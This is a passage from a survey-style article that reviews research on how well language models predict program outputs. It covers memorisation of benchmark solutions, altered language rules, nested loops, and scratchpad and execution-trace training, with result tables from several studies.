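| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 46.8%, 34.5% | 24.0%, 25.5% | 29.8%, 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 80.4%, 75.8% | 68.0%, 69.1% | 18.3%, 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 91.2%, 89.4% | 77.9%, 79.6% | 12.2%, 8.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.3%, 99.5% | 95.8%, 98.5% | 3.6%, 1.5% |
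| o3-mini | 99.9%, 99.8% | 99.9%, 99.9% | 0.0%, 0.0% |

All seven ordinary models did worse on the later originals. Accuracy on the mutants rose slightly for five of the models, and for the other two it fell less than accuracy on the originals. If the later programs were just harder, accuracy on their mutants should have fallen by a similar amount, so earlier exposure to the 2023 solutions, or to similar ones, is the more likely explanation.

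The effect of familiarity persisted on new problems, however. GPT-4o still scored about 10 points higher on the later originals than on their mutants, although it couldn't have seen these solutions in training. Yang and colleagues suggest that people keep writing the same patterns of code, so a new solution may contain little that is new to a model.

Slips account for more of the reversion on the later solutions than on the 2023 ones. On the later solutions, DeepSeek-Coder 33B gave the original's output for 16.0% of mutants and the mutant's output for 12.8% of originals. On the 2023 solutions, the figures were 29.8% and 10.6%. For GPT-4o, the difference between the two rates remained clearer on the later solutions, at 8.6% and 3.7%.

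Searching the training data for copies of a program may also miss what a model has learned from it. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) describes cases in which a model writes code that behaves like a function from its training data but shares almost none of its text. In one case, OLMo-3-32B wrote a function that identifies a credit card's brand from its first digits. Its outputs matched the training function's on nine of ten inputs, while those of a reference model's version matched on none. However, the model could have learned the digits that identify Visa or American Express elsewhere, since they are public facts. The example also concerns writing code, not predicting outputs. Still, if models can store what a function does separately from how it is written, they could recall that behaviour for a program whose text they have never seen.

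Newer benchmarks are designed to make memorised outputs useless. *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (2026) takes code from real repositories, uses a language model to change the code's logic, and runs the new code to get the right answers. *The Path Not Taken* (2026) uses programs from CRUXEval and other public collections, which models may have seen. Besides questions about the given run, it includes questions about how to change the input so that the program takes a different branch, which remembering the usual output does little to answer.

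*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) varies the input as well as the program. A model that has memorized only a published answer should fail when the input changes, but one that has memorized what the program does should still succeed. Detecting the second kind of recall requires changing the program.

### What about direct answers?

Every model in Yang and colleagues' study wrote out its reasoning, so o3-mini's near-perfect scores don't show what it can do in a single forward pass. They also don't show that reasoning models reliably execute every kind of program, because the sampled programs have at most 24 lines and their input lists have three to five items. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) argues that simple programs like those in CRUXEval make models look better at executing code than they are.

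The Counterfeit Conundrum comes closer to testing recall when models answer directly. Gu, Li and colleagues collected incorrect programs that models had written for standard programming tasks, with errors that a weak check would miss. They removed the task descriptions and asked models to predict the programs' outputs. The open models, including CodeLlama 34B and DeepSeek-Coder 33B, answered without written reasoning because it hadn't improved their results, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reasoned before answering.

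A faulty program often gives the right output for some inputs, so the researchers could compare three cases: correct programs, faulty programs on inputs where the fault made no difference, and faulty programs on inputs where it did. The models were much less accurate in the third case than in the other two. All the models except GPT-4 frequently gave the output of a correct program, sometimes more often than the faulty program's actual output. GPT-4 made this error less often.

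The second case is a useful control because it shows that the faulty programs weren't too confusing to execute. But the inputs that expose a fault may be harder, for example because they involve an empty list or repeated items. The models could also have inferred the intended behaviour from the function names, which were unchanged. However, the prompt instructed them to execute the code as provided even if it was incorrect, and its first worked example was a function called add_one that adds 2.

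If models revert to a program's usual output because they know the standard solution, they should do so most often on tasks they solve easily. The researchers found instead that models were slightly better at executing faulty programs for these tasks, which fits the recall explanation less well. But a model that knows a task well may also be better at executing code in general, which could partly offset the effect of recall.

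In *RE-IMAGINE*, Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) mutated CRUXEval programs and asked models for only the answer. They replaced operators with their opposites, changed numbers by up to 10, swapped the branches of conditions and replaced strings with random characters of the same length. Accuracy fell, and they call this a particularly strong sign of memorisation because the edits hardly change how much work a program takes and the CRUXEval problems are public.

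The results don't fully support that conclusion. A random string is probably harder for a model to copy and edit than an ordinary word of the same length. Xu and colleagues also don't report how many of the wrong answers matched the original program's output, which is needed to distinguish recall from added difficulty.

Yang and colleagues' programs would be well suited to a cleaner test that gives the common functions neutral names, requires an answer with no written steps, and counts reversions in both directions. The sampled programs would show how many of these errors to expect from slips alone.

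## What happens when the language's rules or the control flow are unusual?

Besides mutating individual programs, researchers can change the rules of the language, for example by making + subtract. A model that works out each program state from the code and the rules in its prompt should adapt, while one that relies on the usual meaning of + should make predictable errors.

### Python that counts from 1

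*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes an invented language called ThonPy, which is the same as Python except that it numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0.

```
xs = [4, 7, 9]
print(xs[1] + xs[2])
```

Python prints 16 here (7 + 9), while ThonPy prints 11 (4 + 7). A model that applies the new rule to only one of the two items would output 13 or 14.

ThonPy was one of eleven tasks in which the researchers changed a standard assumption. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM 2, with and without written reasoning. They also checked whether each model had understood the new condition by asking a much simpler question, such as which item a single index picks out. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did substantially worse on the altered tasks than on the ordinary ones. Some models failed the programming check, so their low scores may only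 mean that they hadn't understood the rule.

The results for two-digit addition suggest that a base's familiarity matters more than its closeness to base 10. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closest to base 10. Giving GPT-4 up to sixteen worked examples narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the altered tasks may also be somewhat harder, since base 11 has an extra digit. They also found that performance under ordinary and altered conditions tended to rise and fall together, so some of the models' skill carried over.

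### A language defined in the prompt

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this more thoroughly in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, with a benchmark called PLSemanticsBench. It uses a small C-like language with integer variables, assignments, conditions, "while" loops and the commands "break", "continue" and "halt". The prompt contains the rules for executing every construct, followed by a program, and the model has to give the final value of every variable. The programs written by people use random variable names, so the names don't help.

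The rules come in two notations. The fine-grained one, called small-step operational semantics, has 78 rules, each for one elementary step. Suppose a is 7, b is 2 and the program contains the line `c = (a + b);`. The rules replace a with 7, replace b with 2, add the two numbers and store 9 in c. This is the rule for adding:

if v₃ = v₁ + v₂, then ⟨v₁ + v₂, σ⟩ → v₃

The v's are numbers and σ is the program state. The first + is ordinary addition, and the second is the symbol in the program. Changing the first + to a minus is enough to redefine the symbol. The coarse-grained notation, called the K framework, has 36 rules because it leaves out the small steps that reduce the parts of an expression to numbers.

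The researchers created two variants of the language. One swaps six pairs of operators: + and −, * and /, < and >, <= and >=, == and !=, and "and" and "or". The other replaces every operator and keyword with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which rarely appears in models' training data. In this table, ¤ and § stand in for two of those letters.

| Rules | Line | Correct value of c | Value if the model ignores the rules |
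|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | `c = (a + b);` | 9 | 9 |
| Swapped | `c = (a + b);` | 5 | 9 |
| Unfamiliar symbols | `c ¤ (a § b);` | 9 | None in particular |

If models simply have trouble applying a long list of new rules, the second variant should be at least as hard as the first, because it changes more symbols. If they rely on learned meanings, swapping should be harder, because + has a learned meaning that competes with the new rule and an unfamiliar symbol doesn't.

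Swapping is also unforgiving in loops. Written for the swapped rules, the worked program from the first section looks like this:

```
x = 3;
i = 0;
while (i > 4) {
    if ((x % 2) != 1) { x = (x - 5); }
    else { x = (x * 2); };
    i = (i - 1);
};
```

Under those rules, i counts up to 4 and x ends at 1, as before. Under the usual meanings, the loop never starts because 0 isn't greater than 4, so x stays at 3. A model that reverses the comparisons but not the arithmetic would count i downwards, and the loop would never end.

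### Swapping hurts more

The table shows how often models got all the final values right on 162 human-written programs. The first number in each cell is for the coarse-grained rules and the second is for the fine-grained rules. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B is a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

| Model | Standard | Swapped | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, direct answer | 29%, 25% | 4%, 5% | 12%, 12% |
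| Llama 3.3 70B, written reasoning | 75%, 77% | 3%, 2% | 56%, 48% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, direct answer | 29%, 33% | 4%, 4% | 12%, 19% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, written reasoning | 77%, 69% | 8%, 3% | 56%, 33% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 93%, 95% | 21%, 3% | 72%, 77% |
| QwQ-32B | 98%, 98% | 71%, 7% | 82%, 86% |
| o3-mini | 100%, 100% | 41%, 63% | 84%, 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99%, 100% | 79%, 79% | 94%, 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100%, 99% | 97%, 98% | 94%, 100% |

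Swapping operators hurt accuracy more than unfamiliar symbols did for all eleven models, except Gemini 2.5 Pro under the coarse-grained rules. When they reasoned in writing, the four models without special training in reasoning got 65% to 78% right under standard rules but only 2% to 8% with swapped operators. Compared with answering directly, written reasoning made these four models far more accurate under standard rules and also helped with unfamiliar symbols, but it did not help with swapped operators.

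Even so, these four models gave the right final value for 28% to 39% of the variables in a typical swapped program. The models may be executing the program but using the ordinary meanings, which would still give the right value for any variable that the program sets to a number and never changes. The scores don't prove this, because they don't measure how many of the wrong answers match the ordinary meanings.

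Rare letters can take several tokens each, which alone could have made the second variant harder. So the researchers repeated the test on GPT-4o-mini with symbols that each take one token. Accuracy with direct answers was 6% to 7%, compared with about 8% for the original letters, so the extra tokens weren't the problem. Scores with written reasoning were also slightly lower with the single-token symbols, although the model's scores for the original letters were lower in this check than in the main results.

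### When most of the program never runs

PLSemanticsBench also has programs that a model translated from contest solutions and programs generated by a fuzzer. A fuzzer is a tool that generates random valid code to test compilers. The table compares typical programs of each kind and gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy, again with the coarse-grained rules first.

| | Written by people | Translated | Machine-generated |
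|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code (median) | 19 | 106 | 794 |
| Steps in the run (median) | 20 | 180 | 190 |
| Levels of nested loops in the text (median) | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Levels of nested loops that run (median) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini, standard rules | 100%, 99% | 94%, 94% | 69%, 69% |
| Gemini, swapped | 97%, 98% | 85%, 87% | 26%, 39% |
| Gemini, unfamiliar symbols | 94%, 100% | 91%, 93% | 49%, 47% |

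Gemini did much worse on the machine-generated programs than on the translated ones, but they take hardly more steps, so run length can't explain the gap. The deep nesting doesn't directly explain it either, since the typical run enters only one level of loops. Most of the code in these programs never runs, and the model has to work out which parts do. The lines are also denser. One sets K to `(((((d * (-5)) + y) + (-5)) - (-K)) - (-5))`, where a single sign error gives the wrong value.

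The scoring exaggerates the collapse in accuracy, because an answer counts as correct only if every variable is right, and these programs have many. In an average machine-generated program, Gemini still got 94% to 95% of the variables right under standard rules, but 53% or 71% under swapped rules, depending on the notation.

Thimmaiah and colleagues used a regression on measures of control flow, data flow and size to find out which features of a program predict failure. The regression estimates how much the odds of a correct answer change when one measure rises from its 25th to its 75th percentile and the others stay fixed. They left out models that were right more than 90% of the time because these made too few mistakes to analyse.

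For the programs written by people, the depth of the loops that actually ran was usually the strongest predictor of whether a model got the program right. When Llama 3.3 70B answered directly with the fine-grained rules, deeper loops lowered its odds of a correct answer by 40%. If it got 25% of programs right at the lower depth, it would get about 17% right at the higher one.

For the translated programs, only QwQ-32B made enough mistakes to analyse. Its strongest predictors were data flow (how often the program uses and redefines variables), which lowered the odds by 28% with the fine-grained rules, and the amount of code, which lowered them by 27% with the coarse-grained rules. For the machine-generated programs, the number of assignments that ran was the strongest predictor in almost every case, lowering the odds by 21% to 31%.

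We would expect the last result from stepwise simulation, because each update is another chance to make a mistake. The first is harder to interpret. In the human-written programs, run length had almost no effect after the regression controlled for loop depth, but run length and loop depth tend to rise together, so the regression can't cleanly separate their effects. The range between the two percentiles may also be too narrow to show an effect if most runs are short and a few are very long.

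### Right answers, wrong traces

In the benchmark's other two tasks, the model must give the rules as well as the result. In one, it gets a single statement and the program state before it, and lists the rules that apply, in order. This requires almost no variable tracking. Gemini got between 90% and 99% of these lists right under all conditions. With the coarse-grained rules, most other models still did worse when operators were swapped, and o3-mini fell from 93% to 65%. With the fine-grained rules, many scored below 50% even under standard meanings, which left less room for their scores to fall when operators were swapped.

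In the other task, models must produce the complete execution trace, with the rule and the program state at every step. Only four models produced any fully correct traces, even for the programs written by people. Gemini did best, with 25% correct under the coarse-grained rules and 32% under the fine-grained ones. QwQ-32B got 18% under the coarse-grained rules and none under the fine-grained ones.

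Gemini gave the right final values for nearly every program but wrote an exact trace for less than a third. It could still have reached those values by working through the programs step by step, because one wrong rule number makes the whole trace count as wrong, and a typical run has 20 steps. A model that got each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would write a perfect trace only 36% of the time. It could easily mislabel a step and still compute the right value.

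### Will the program stop with an error?

Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, tested a simpler task in the same language. The model must predict whether a program runs without an error and, if not, identify which rule defines the error. They took 491 valid programs and made five faulty versions of each, using these faults: a "break" outside a loop, a "continue" outside a loop, a division by zero, a remainder operation with a zero divisor, and an undeclared variable. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

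These are the results for some of the best models on the programs written by people, with the coarse-grained rules first:

| Model | Standard | Swapped | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B, direct answer | 90%, 87% | 75%, 78% | 32%, 45% |
| Ministral 3 14B, written reasoning | 99%, 99% | 79%, 78% | 91%, 89% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, direct answer | 70%, 92% | 57%, 71% | 39%, 45% |
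| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, written reasoning | 99%, 97% | 81%, 78% | 72%, 68% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 99%, 98% | 77%, 71% | 98%, 88% |

Across all models, unfamiliar symbols lowered accuracy by a median of 32 points and swapping lowered it by 19. In PLSemanticsBench, swapping lowered accuracy more. The larger drop from unfamiliar symbols seems at first to count against the idea that learned meanings are the main problem.

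But swapping operators can hide only some of these errors. The swapped variant doesn't change "break", "continue" or the remainder operator, and an undeclared variable is an error whatever the operators mean. The main error that swapping can hide is division by zero, because a program written for the swapped rules divides 3045 by zero with `(3045 * 0)`, which looks harmless. These programs are a sixth of the total, so a model that ignored the swaps completely would miss them but could still score up to 83%. No model scored more than 81% with swapped operators, so the results are compatible with every model having ignored the swaps, and Marinov and colleagues do report that division by zero became harder to identify.

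Unfamiliar symbols affect many more of the programs than swapped operators do, because they also replace the keywords. This increased errors involving "break" and "continue" the most. Writing out its reasoning raised Ministral 3 14B's accuracy with unfamiliar symbols from 32% to 91% under the coarse-grained rules, but only from 75% to 79% with swapped operators. Unlike a strange letter, a familiar operator such as a multiplication sign gives the model no obvious reason to look up its meaning.

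When the models were wrong, they often predicted that a faulty program would run normally. On the translated programs, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B did this in 695 of its 822 mistakes. Under standard rules it got 97% to 98% of these programs right, so it did not generally overlook errors. Divisions by zero written as multiplications can account for at most 330 of the 695. Others may come from errors inside loops like the one above, where the failing code seems never to run if one reads the comparison in the usual way.

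Some mistakes had little to do with execution. In a five-line program, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B correctly identified a remainder after division by zero but cited rule 24 instead of rule 23, so its answer counted as wrong.

### Nested loops and irrelevant code in ordinary Python

Control flow can be difficult for models even when every symbol has its usual meaning. La Malfa and colleagues also tested GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and older models on loops nested up to nine deep. Each extra level adds only a little text but multiplies the number of steps. They kept the results between −1,024 and 1,024 so large numbers wouldn't add to the difficulty. Accuracy fell most sharply beyond two levels.

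When the loops came one after another instead of being nested, GPT-4 and Llama 3 did no worse as the number of loops rose to nine. This experiment used a more lenient score, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The result still suggests that nesting is harder than having many loops, which agrees with the regression for human-written programs.

Llama 3 was the best of these models on code without loops and on separate loops, but GPT-4 was clearly better on nested ones. In its recorded answers for deeply nested loops, GPT-4 recognised a pattern and stated the result without writing out the passes. When the researchers asked for the program state after every pass, GPT-4's accuracy fell, while Llama 3's rose slightly. GPT-4 seems to have done better on nested loops because it didn't simulate them.

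Whether this is a shortcut algorithm or a surface heuristic depends on what it would do if the pattern broke. An early exit is one way to break it:

```
total = 0
for i in range(4):
    for j in range(4):
        if j == i:
            break
        for k in range(4):
            total = total + 1
print(total)
```

Without the condition and the "break", the program prints 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so multiplying is a valid shortcut. With them, it prints 24, because the middle loop completes 0, 1, 2 and 3 passes as i goes from 0 to 3. A wrong answer would also suggest which mistake the model made. A model that multiplied and ignored the exit would output 64. One that treated "break" like "continue", skipping one pass instead of leaving the loop, would output 48. One that ran an extra pass before leaving the loop would output 40.

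These studies mainly report accuracy, which can't distinguish these mistakes, so they provide little evidence on whether models tend to be off by one loop pass or to take the branch that programs usually take. The machine-generated programs in PLSemanticsBench contain many early exits, but the results don't separate the effect of those exits from the effects of the programs' other features.

La Malfa and colleagues also tested programs of 20 or 30 instructions in which only some instructions affected the variable they asked about. GPT-4 and Llama 3 were more accurate when fewer instructions mattered. This is evidence against the most literal kind of simulation, in which a model executes every line. A model that traced back from the variable and executed only the relevant lines would still be following the program's semantics, and it would have fewer chances to make a mistake.

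However, having to skip code can make models less accurate, as *CodeCrash* showed when it added code to programs. The machine-generated programs probably cause the same problem on a larger scale, since a model can ignore a branch only after working out that it won't run.

The sorting experiments included recursive routines, which call themselves on parts of the list, and others that use loops. GPT-3.5-Turbo did well on the standard algorithms. On less common ones, it began by tracing the steps as it should but failed even on short lists.

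GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 also made mistakes with bubble sort, often leaving out the repeats when a long list contained the same number more than once. Bubble sort only swaps neighbouring items, so carrying out the swaps can't remove a number, even if every comparison is wrong. The researchers suggest that the models assign a low probability to a repeated number as the next token in a sorted list. The missing items suggest that the models were writing a plausible sorted list, although they might also have dropped an item while copying the list from one written step to the next.

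### Overriding a habit or executing a program?

A model that fails under swapped rules may still execute ordinary programs step by step, and fail only because it uses the wrong operation at each step. In the notation of the first section, δ gives the next state from the current one. Swapping operators tests whether a model can replace δ with another rule, not whether it applies δ repeatedly. Llama 3.3 70B's 3% accuracy with swapped operators is therefore weak evidence about how it reached 75% with the usual ones.

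The results for QwQ-32B support this objection. It got 71% of the swapped programs right with the coarse-grained rules and 7% with the fine-grained ones, even though the programs and correct answers were the same. It could evidently carry out the computation, and the notation seems to have affected whether it applied the new meanings. Models that reason in writing could also separate the two tasks by first rewriting the program in ordinary symbols and then executing it as usual.

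It is less plausible that the models misunderstood their instructions. Thimmaiah and colleagues first asked them multiple-choice questions that required matching rules with descriptions in plain English. Most models were almost perfect under all three sets of rules, including the swapped set, and the weakest scored about 80% to 90%. The models could recognise a rule that makes + subtract but didn't apply it when executing programs.

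Habit doesn't explain all of the errors. The unfamiliar symbols had no learned meaning to override, but the four models without special training in reasoning still lost 19 to 40 points when they reasoned in writing. Some of this loss may come from the difficulty of reading strange code, as with misleadingly similar variable names. Adding even the standard rules to the prompt lowered the accuracy of direct answers, with Qwen2.5 32B falling from 50% to 29% or 33%, so long and technical prompts also reduce accuracy by themselves.

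In short programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used the swapped meanings correctly. In the machine-generated programs, swapping lowered its accuracy by 30 to 43 points compared with the standard rules. Run length alone doesn't explain this drop, since swapping lowered accuracy by only 7 to 9 points in translated programs with about as many steps. The machine-generated lines contain many more operators, and the model can slip back into the usual meaning at each one.

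Comparing each wrong answer with the program's output under ordinary rules would help separate failures to follow the changed rules from failures of execution. For the rewritten worked program, an answer of 3 would suggest that the model had kept the ordinary meanings and executed them correctly. An answer that fits neither set of rules would point to a mistake in execution, or to a mixture of the two.

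## Does writing out the steps make a model execute the program?

When a model writes out its steps, the text serves as its memory, and each forward pass only has to produce the next state. In the worked program, that might mean turning a written 8 into a 4. The number of layers then no longer limits how many updates the model can make, though the amount of text it can write still does.

GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro both predicted far more outputs correctly with reasoning set to high. But a model could write plausible steps and get its answer some other way. For the written steps to count as execution, each step has to follow from the one before, and the answer has to follow from the last step.

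### Scratchpads

In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye, Andreassen and colleagues trained language models to write their intermediate results in a "scratchpad". For programs, the scratchpad was an execution trace that showed each line as it ran and the values of the local variables after it. They used the same family of Google models as Austin and colleagues, who had found that even the largest could rarely predict a program's output.

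*Show Your Work* suggests that scratchpads, besides giving a model more computation and a memory, should keep small errors from building up. Activations can be slightly off, and the inaccuracy can grow as the network keeps computing with them. Writing a value down forces the model to choose a specific token, so an activation that only approximately represents 8 becomes exactly 8. But if the model writes 9 instead, every later step starts from 9.

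| Task | Direct answer | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomials, examples in the prompt | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Polynomials, after fine-tuning | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Artificial Python programs, examples in the prompt | 11% | 26.5% |
| Artificial Python programs, after fine-tuning | 20% | 41.5% |
| Python programs written by people, after fine-tuning | 10.3% | 26.6% |

The 26.5% depends on lenient scoring. The model kept calling the result v0 instead of renaming it "output", and would have scored about zero under the original rule. The last row compares the best version of each method by the share of tasks on which the model got all three inputs right. A model evidently has to learn how to trace before tracing helps. When both methods had only 374 training tasks, direct answers scored 10.3% and scratchpads 5.1%. Scratchpads overtook direct answers after Nye and colleagues added traces of 17,000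 programs the model had written, then traces of contest solutions and millions of single executed lines.

Scratchpads seem to help because the model writes out the steps when it answers, not because they give it more to learn from in training. Nye and colleagues tested this on addition by training a model with scratchpads and then retraining it to answer directly. The retrained model did no better than one that had never used a scratchpad.

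### A model trained on 120 million traced functions

In *CWM* (2025), researchers at Meta applied the idea on a far larger scale. Their Code World Model has 32 billion parameters, and its training data included traces of more than 120 million Python functions. In these traces, the values of the local variables come before each line that runs, and two dots replace any value that hasn't changed. This is how the first two passes of the worked program would look, without the markers that separate the parts:

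| Variables before the line | Line that runs |
|---|---|
| none | `x = 3` |
| x: 3 | `for i in range(4):` |
| x: .., i: 0 | `if x % 2 == 1:` |
| x: .., i: .. | `x = x + 5` |
| x: 8, i: .. | `for i in range(4):` |
| x: .., i: 1 | `if x % 2 == 1:` |
| x: .., i: .. | `x = x // 2` |
| x: 4, i: .. | `for i in range(4):` |

The researchers tested the model on CRUXEval in four ways, both before and after reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards successful answers.

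| How the model answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, from an ordinary prompt | 67.8% | 66.6% |
| Directly, in the trace format | 59.1% | 58.1% |
| With a full trace | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| With reasoning in ordinary language | 83.3% | 94.3% |

The two rows in the trace format make the cleanest comparison because the model and notation are the same. Writing out every line and state, instead of going straight to the return value, raises accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. For comparison, when Gu and colleagues released CRUXEval in January 2024, the best open models got 44% of the outputs right.

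After reinforcement learning, ordinary reasoning did better than a full trace, even though a trace is closer to what an interpreter does. The reasoning was also longer, averaging 1,164 tokens against 497 for the trace. Being able to check a result, spell out a difficult string or retry a step may help the model, and the trace format allows none of these.

Written reasoning can also reach conclusions that no finite trace can, such as that a program runs forever. In one test, models had to say whether each of 230 programs stops. The programs were translated from C into Python, and half of them never stop. The Code World Model got 37% right when it answered directly and 94% when it reasoned first. Always answering that the program stops would have scored 50%. In one example, the model worked through a few inputs and then generalised to all of them. Qwen3-32B also reached about 94% with reasoning,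 so the ability doesn't seem to depend on Meta's traces. When a model predicts an output by noticing that every two passes add 1 to a variable, it is also using a shortcut algorithm, but writing it out.

### Traces in plain language

Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, trained models on execution traces written as explanations in ordinary language. They recorded runs of about 30 million Python functions and 35,000 contest solutions, and had Qwen3-32B rewrite the traces. They discarded any explanation that ended with the wrong output and fine-tuned other models on the remaining 80 million or so. Including these explanations in the training data raised a 3-billion-parameter model's CRUXEval score from 37.5% to 68.0%, and a 7-billion-parameter model's from 48.5% to 75.5%.

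The second stage was reinforcement learning on about 143,000 combinations of contest program, input and output. The model reasoned about what the program would print and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. After this stage, the 7-billion-parameter model predicted 79.7% of outputs correctly on one set of contest programs. A version not trained on the explanations reached 75.7%, so rewards for correct outputs alone can develop much of the skill.

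Maimon and colleagues also tested whether models can execute code they have written themselves, which earlier work had found difficult. The released Code World Model correctly predicted 57.7% and 68.6% of the outputs of its own programs on two sets of contest problems. Versions they trained only to predict outputs reached 85.0% and 88.6%. A version trained both to solve problems and to predict outputs used its predictions to repair its own solutions. It solved 63.2% of the first set, compared with 60.8% for a version trained only to solve problems. Using real outputs raised this to 65.3%, so predicted outputs provided about half the benefit of real ones.

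This training rewards the right output however the model reaches it, because the filter on the explanations and the reward in the second stage both check only the final result. Maimon and colleagues also see it as an advantage that the model can summarise a long loop in its explanation, for example by stating that the loop reverses a string. As with familiar sorting routines, this shortcut is sound only if the model has checked what the code does.

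### Long traces and awkward strings

*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) examined where the Code World Model's full traces fail. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the model predicted 85.0% of CRUXEval outputs correctly, got 14.2% wrong and ran out of tokens on the other 0.8%. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, it got 91.4% right, and almost half of its failures were traces that exceeded the limit.

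Tracing uses many tokens because it records every step. The worked program makes only four passes through its loop but takes 15 steps, and a thousand passes would take 3,003. The Code World Model's traces on CRUXEval average about 23 tokens per step. At that rate, 8,000 tokens would cover a little over a hundred passes of the worked loop, and a thousand passes would need about 69,000. A model that used the fact that x returns to 3 every six passes could give the answer in a few lines. On long runs, then, a model that finds a shortcut is more likely to finish within a token limit than one that faithfully executes every step.

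Most of the wrong answers involved strings. On CRUXEval, strings made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong answers. On HumanEval, the figures were 17% and 44%. Typical mistakes involved methods that trim, split or centre a string, and positions near its ends. GPT-4's answer for "xxxxaaee" in the first section was also a trimming mistake.

To separate the effect of value type from that of program structure, Rahmani nested simple functions inside one another. With five nested functions on numbers, lists, sets and other non-string values, the model got all 70 programs right. On strings, its accuracy fell from 75% with two nested functions to 58% with three, 39% with four and 25% with five, even though he had kept only string functions that the model applied correctly at least 90% of the time on their own.

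A constant error rate per call can't explain this decline. If the model got each call right 87% of the time, it would get about 75% of the two-function programs right, as it did, but it would also get 49% of the five-function ones right, which is more than it did. The later calls must therefore be harder, perhaps because the earlier ones turn an ordinary string into an unusual one.

Rahmani blames the way models divide text into tokens. For example, "-." is a single token when it stands alone, but in "a-.-.b" the same characters fall into other tokens. A model that has to split the string at "-." therefore can't simply look for a matching token. This explanation fits the results, but he didn't test it on a model that reads single characters. String methods may also be harder because their rules have more special cases.

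He also rewrote the programs the model got wrong, for instance by splitting a nested expression into several assignments, so that the trace would include more intermediate values. This raised accuracy on CRUXEval from 85.0% to 90.4%. Because he rewrote only the failures, the score could not fall, and the experiment doesn't show how often the same edits would have made a right answer wrong.

### The model loses its place, not the values

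To test long runs, Rahmani used the permutation task that Siems and colleagues had turned into code. The programs have 8 to 128 lines, each of which rearranges the values of five variables. The Code World Model's accuracy fell sharply beyond 64 lines, even though the model wrote out all five values after every line. GPT-5 also got worse as the programs grew longer.

Most failures began when the model copied the wrong line from the program as the next one to run. In one of Rahmani's illustrations, the model correctly writes that a, b and c are 6, 8 and 6. The next line should be `a, b, c = b, a, c`, which gives 8, 6 and 6, but the model writes `a, b, c = c, a, b` and then the values 6, 6 and 8. Those values are correct for the line it wrote.

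Rahmani then supplied the correct line at every step and let the model predict only the values. The model was still right 90% of the time after 128 lines. If mistakes are equally likely at every line and never cancel out, it gets about one update in 1,200 wrong. In this task, then, the model fails because a single wrong step, usually the choice of line, makes everything after it wrong, rather than because it gradually loses track of the values.

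One reason may be that the traces record the variables but not the position in the program, while a real interpreter tracks both. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM*, note that "program state" originally included the program counter, which marks the current point in the run. The Code World Model has to infer its position from the text of the last line it wrote. There are only 120 ways to rearrange five variables, so in a program of 128 random rearrangements, many lines will occur more than once, and their text won't identify their position. When it answered directly, Qwen2.5-Coder also did worse on several identical lines than on a loop. Adding line numbers to the traces would be a simple way to test this explanation.

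Supplying the right line prevents only copying errors here, because the lines always run in order. In a program with branches, the next line also depends on the values, so a wrong value can lead to a wrong line, and errors in values are harder to separate from errors in choosing the line.

### Right outputs with faulty steps

Nye and colleagues reported how often their model's output was correct and how often its entire trace was correct. A fully correct trace always ends in the correct output, so subtracting the second rate from the first shows how often the model gave a correct output with a faulty trace.

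| Training data for the traces | Outputs right | Traces fully right | Share of right outputs with a faulty trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 374 tasks | 24.6% | 6.7% | 73% |
| With the model's own programs added | 35.5% | 26.8% | 25% |
| With contest solutions and single lines added too | 46.0% | 41.9% | 9% |

After little training, most of the model's correct answers came with faulty traces, but after more training, nearly all came with correct ones. A faulty trace doesn't necessarily mean the model guessed, because the error may be in a variable that doesn't affect the output, or only in the notation. Notation may have been the problem for Gemini 2.5 Pro when it had to cite a rule at every step.

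*CWM* doesn't give this count, but its figures suggest that errors cluster in a few traces. On CRUXEval, an average trace had about 20 steps, and 96.9% of its states were right. If errors were independent, only about 53% of 20-step traces would have no errors, yet 88% of the outputs were right. Most likely, most traces contain no errors and a few contain many, which is what we would expect if a model computes each state from the one before and carries its mistakes forward.

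Chen, Li and colleagues found much less agreement between steps and outputs in 15 models from 2023 and early 2024. They asked the models four separate questions about a program's execution: whether a given line runs, what value and type a variable has after that line, which line runs next, and what the program returns. The models mostly answered without written reasoning.

| Model | Does the line run? | Variable | Next line | Output |
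|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 34B | 61.5% | 47.5% | 29.2% | 65.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.8% | 51.6% | 48.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.4% | 71.4% | 57.7% | 82.6% |
| Average of all 15 | 61.0% | 35.6% | 19.4% | 61.8% |

They also scored how well the answers fit together. A model gets a full point for answering all four questions correctly, half a point if it gets only the first three right, a quarter for only the first two, and an eighth for only the first. Any other pattern, such as a right output after a wrong value, earns nothing. GPT-4 Turbo scored 42.5 out of 100, and the average was 10.3.

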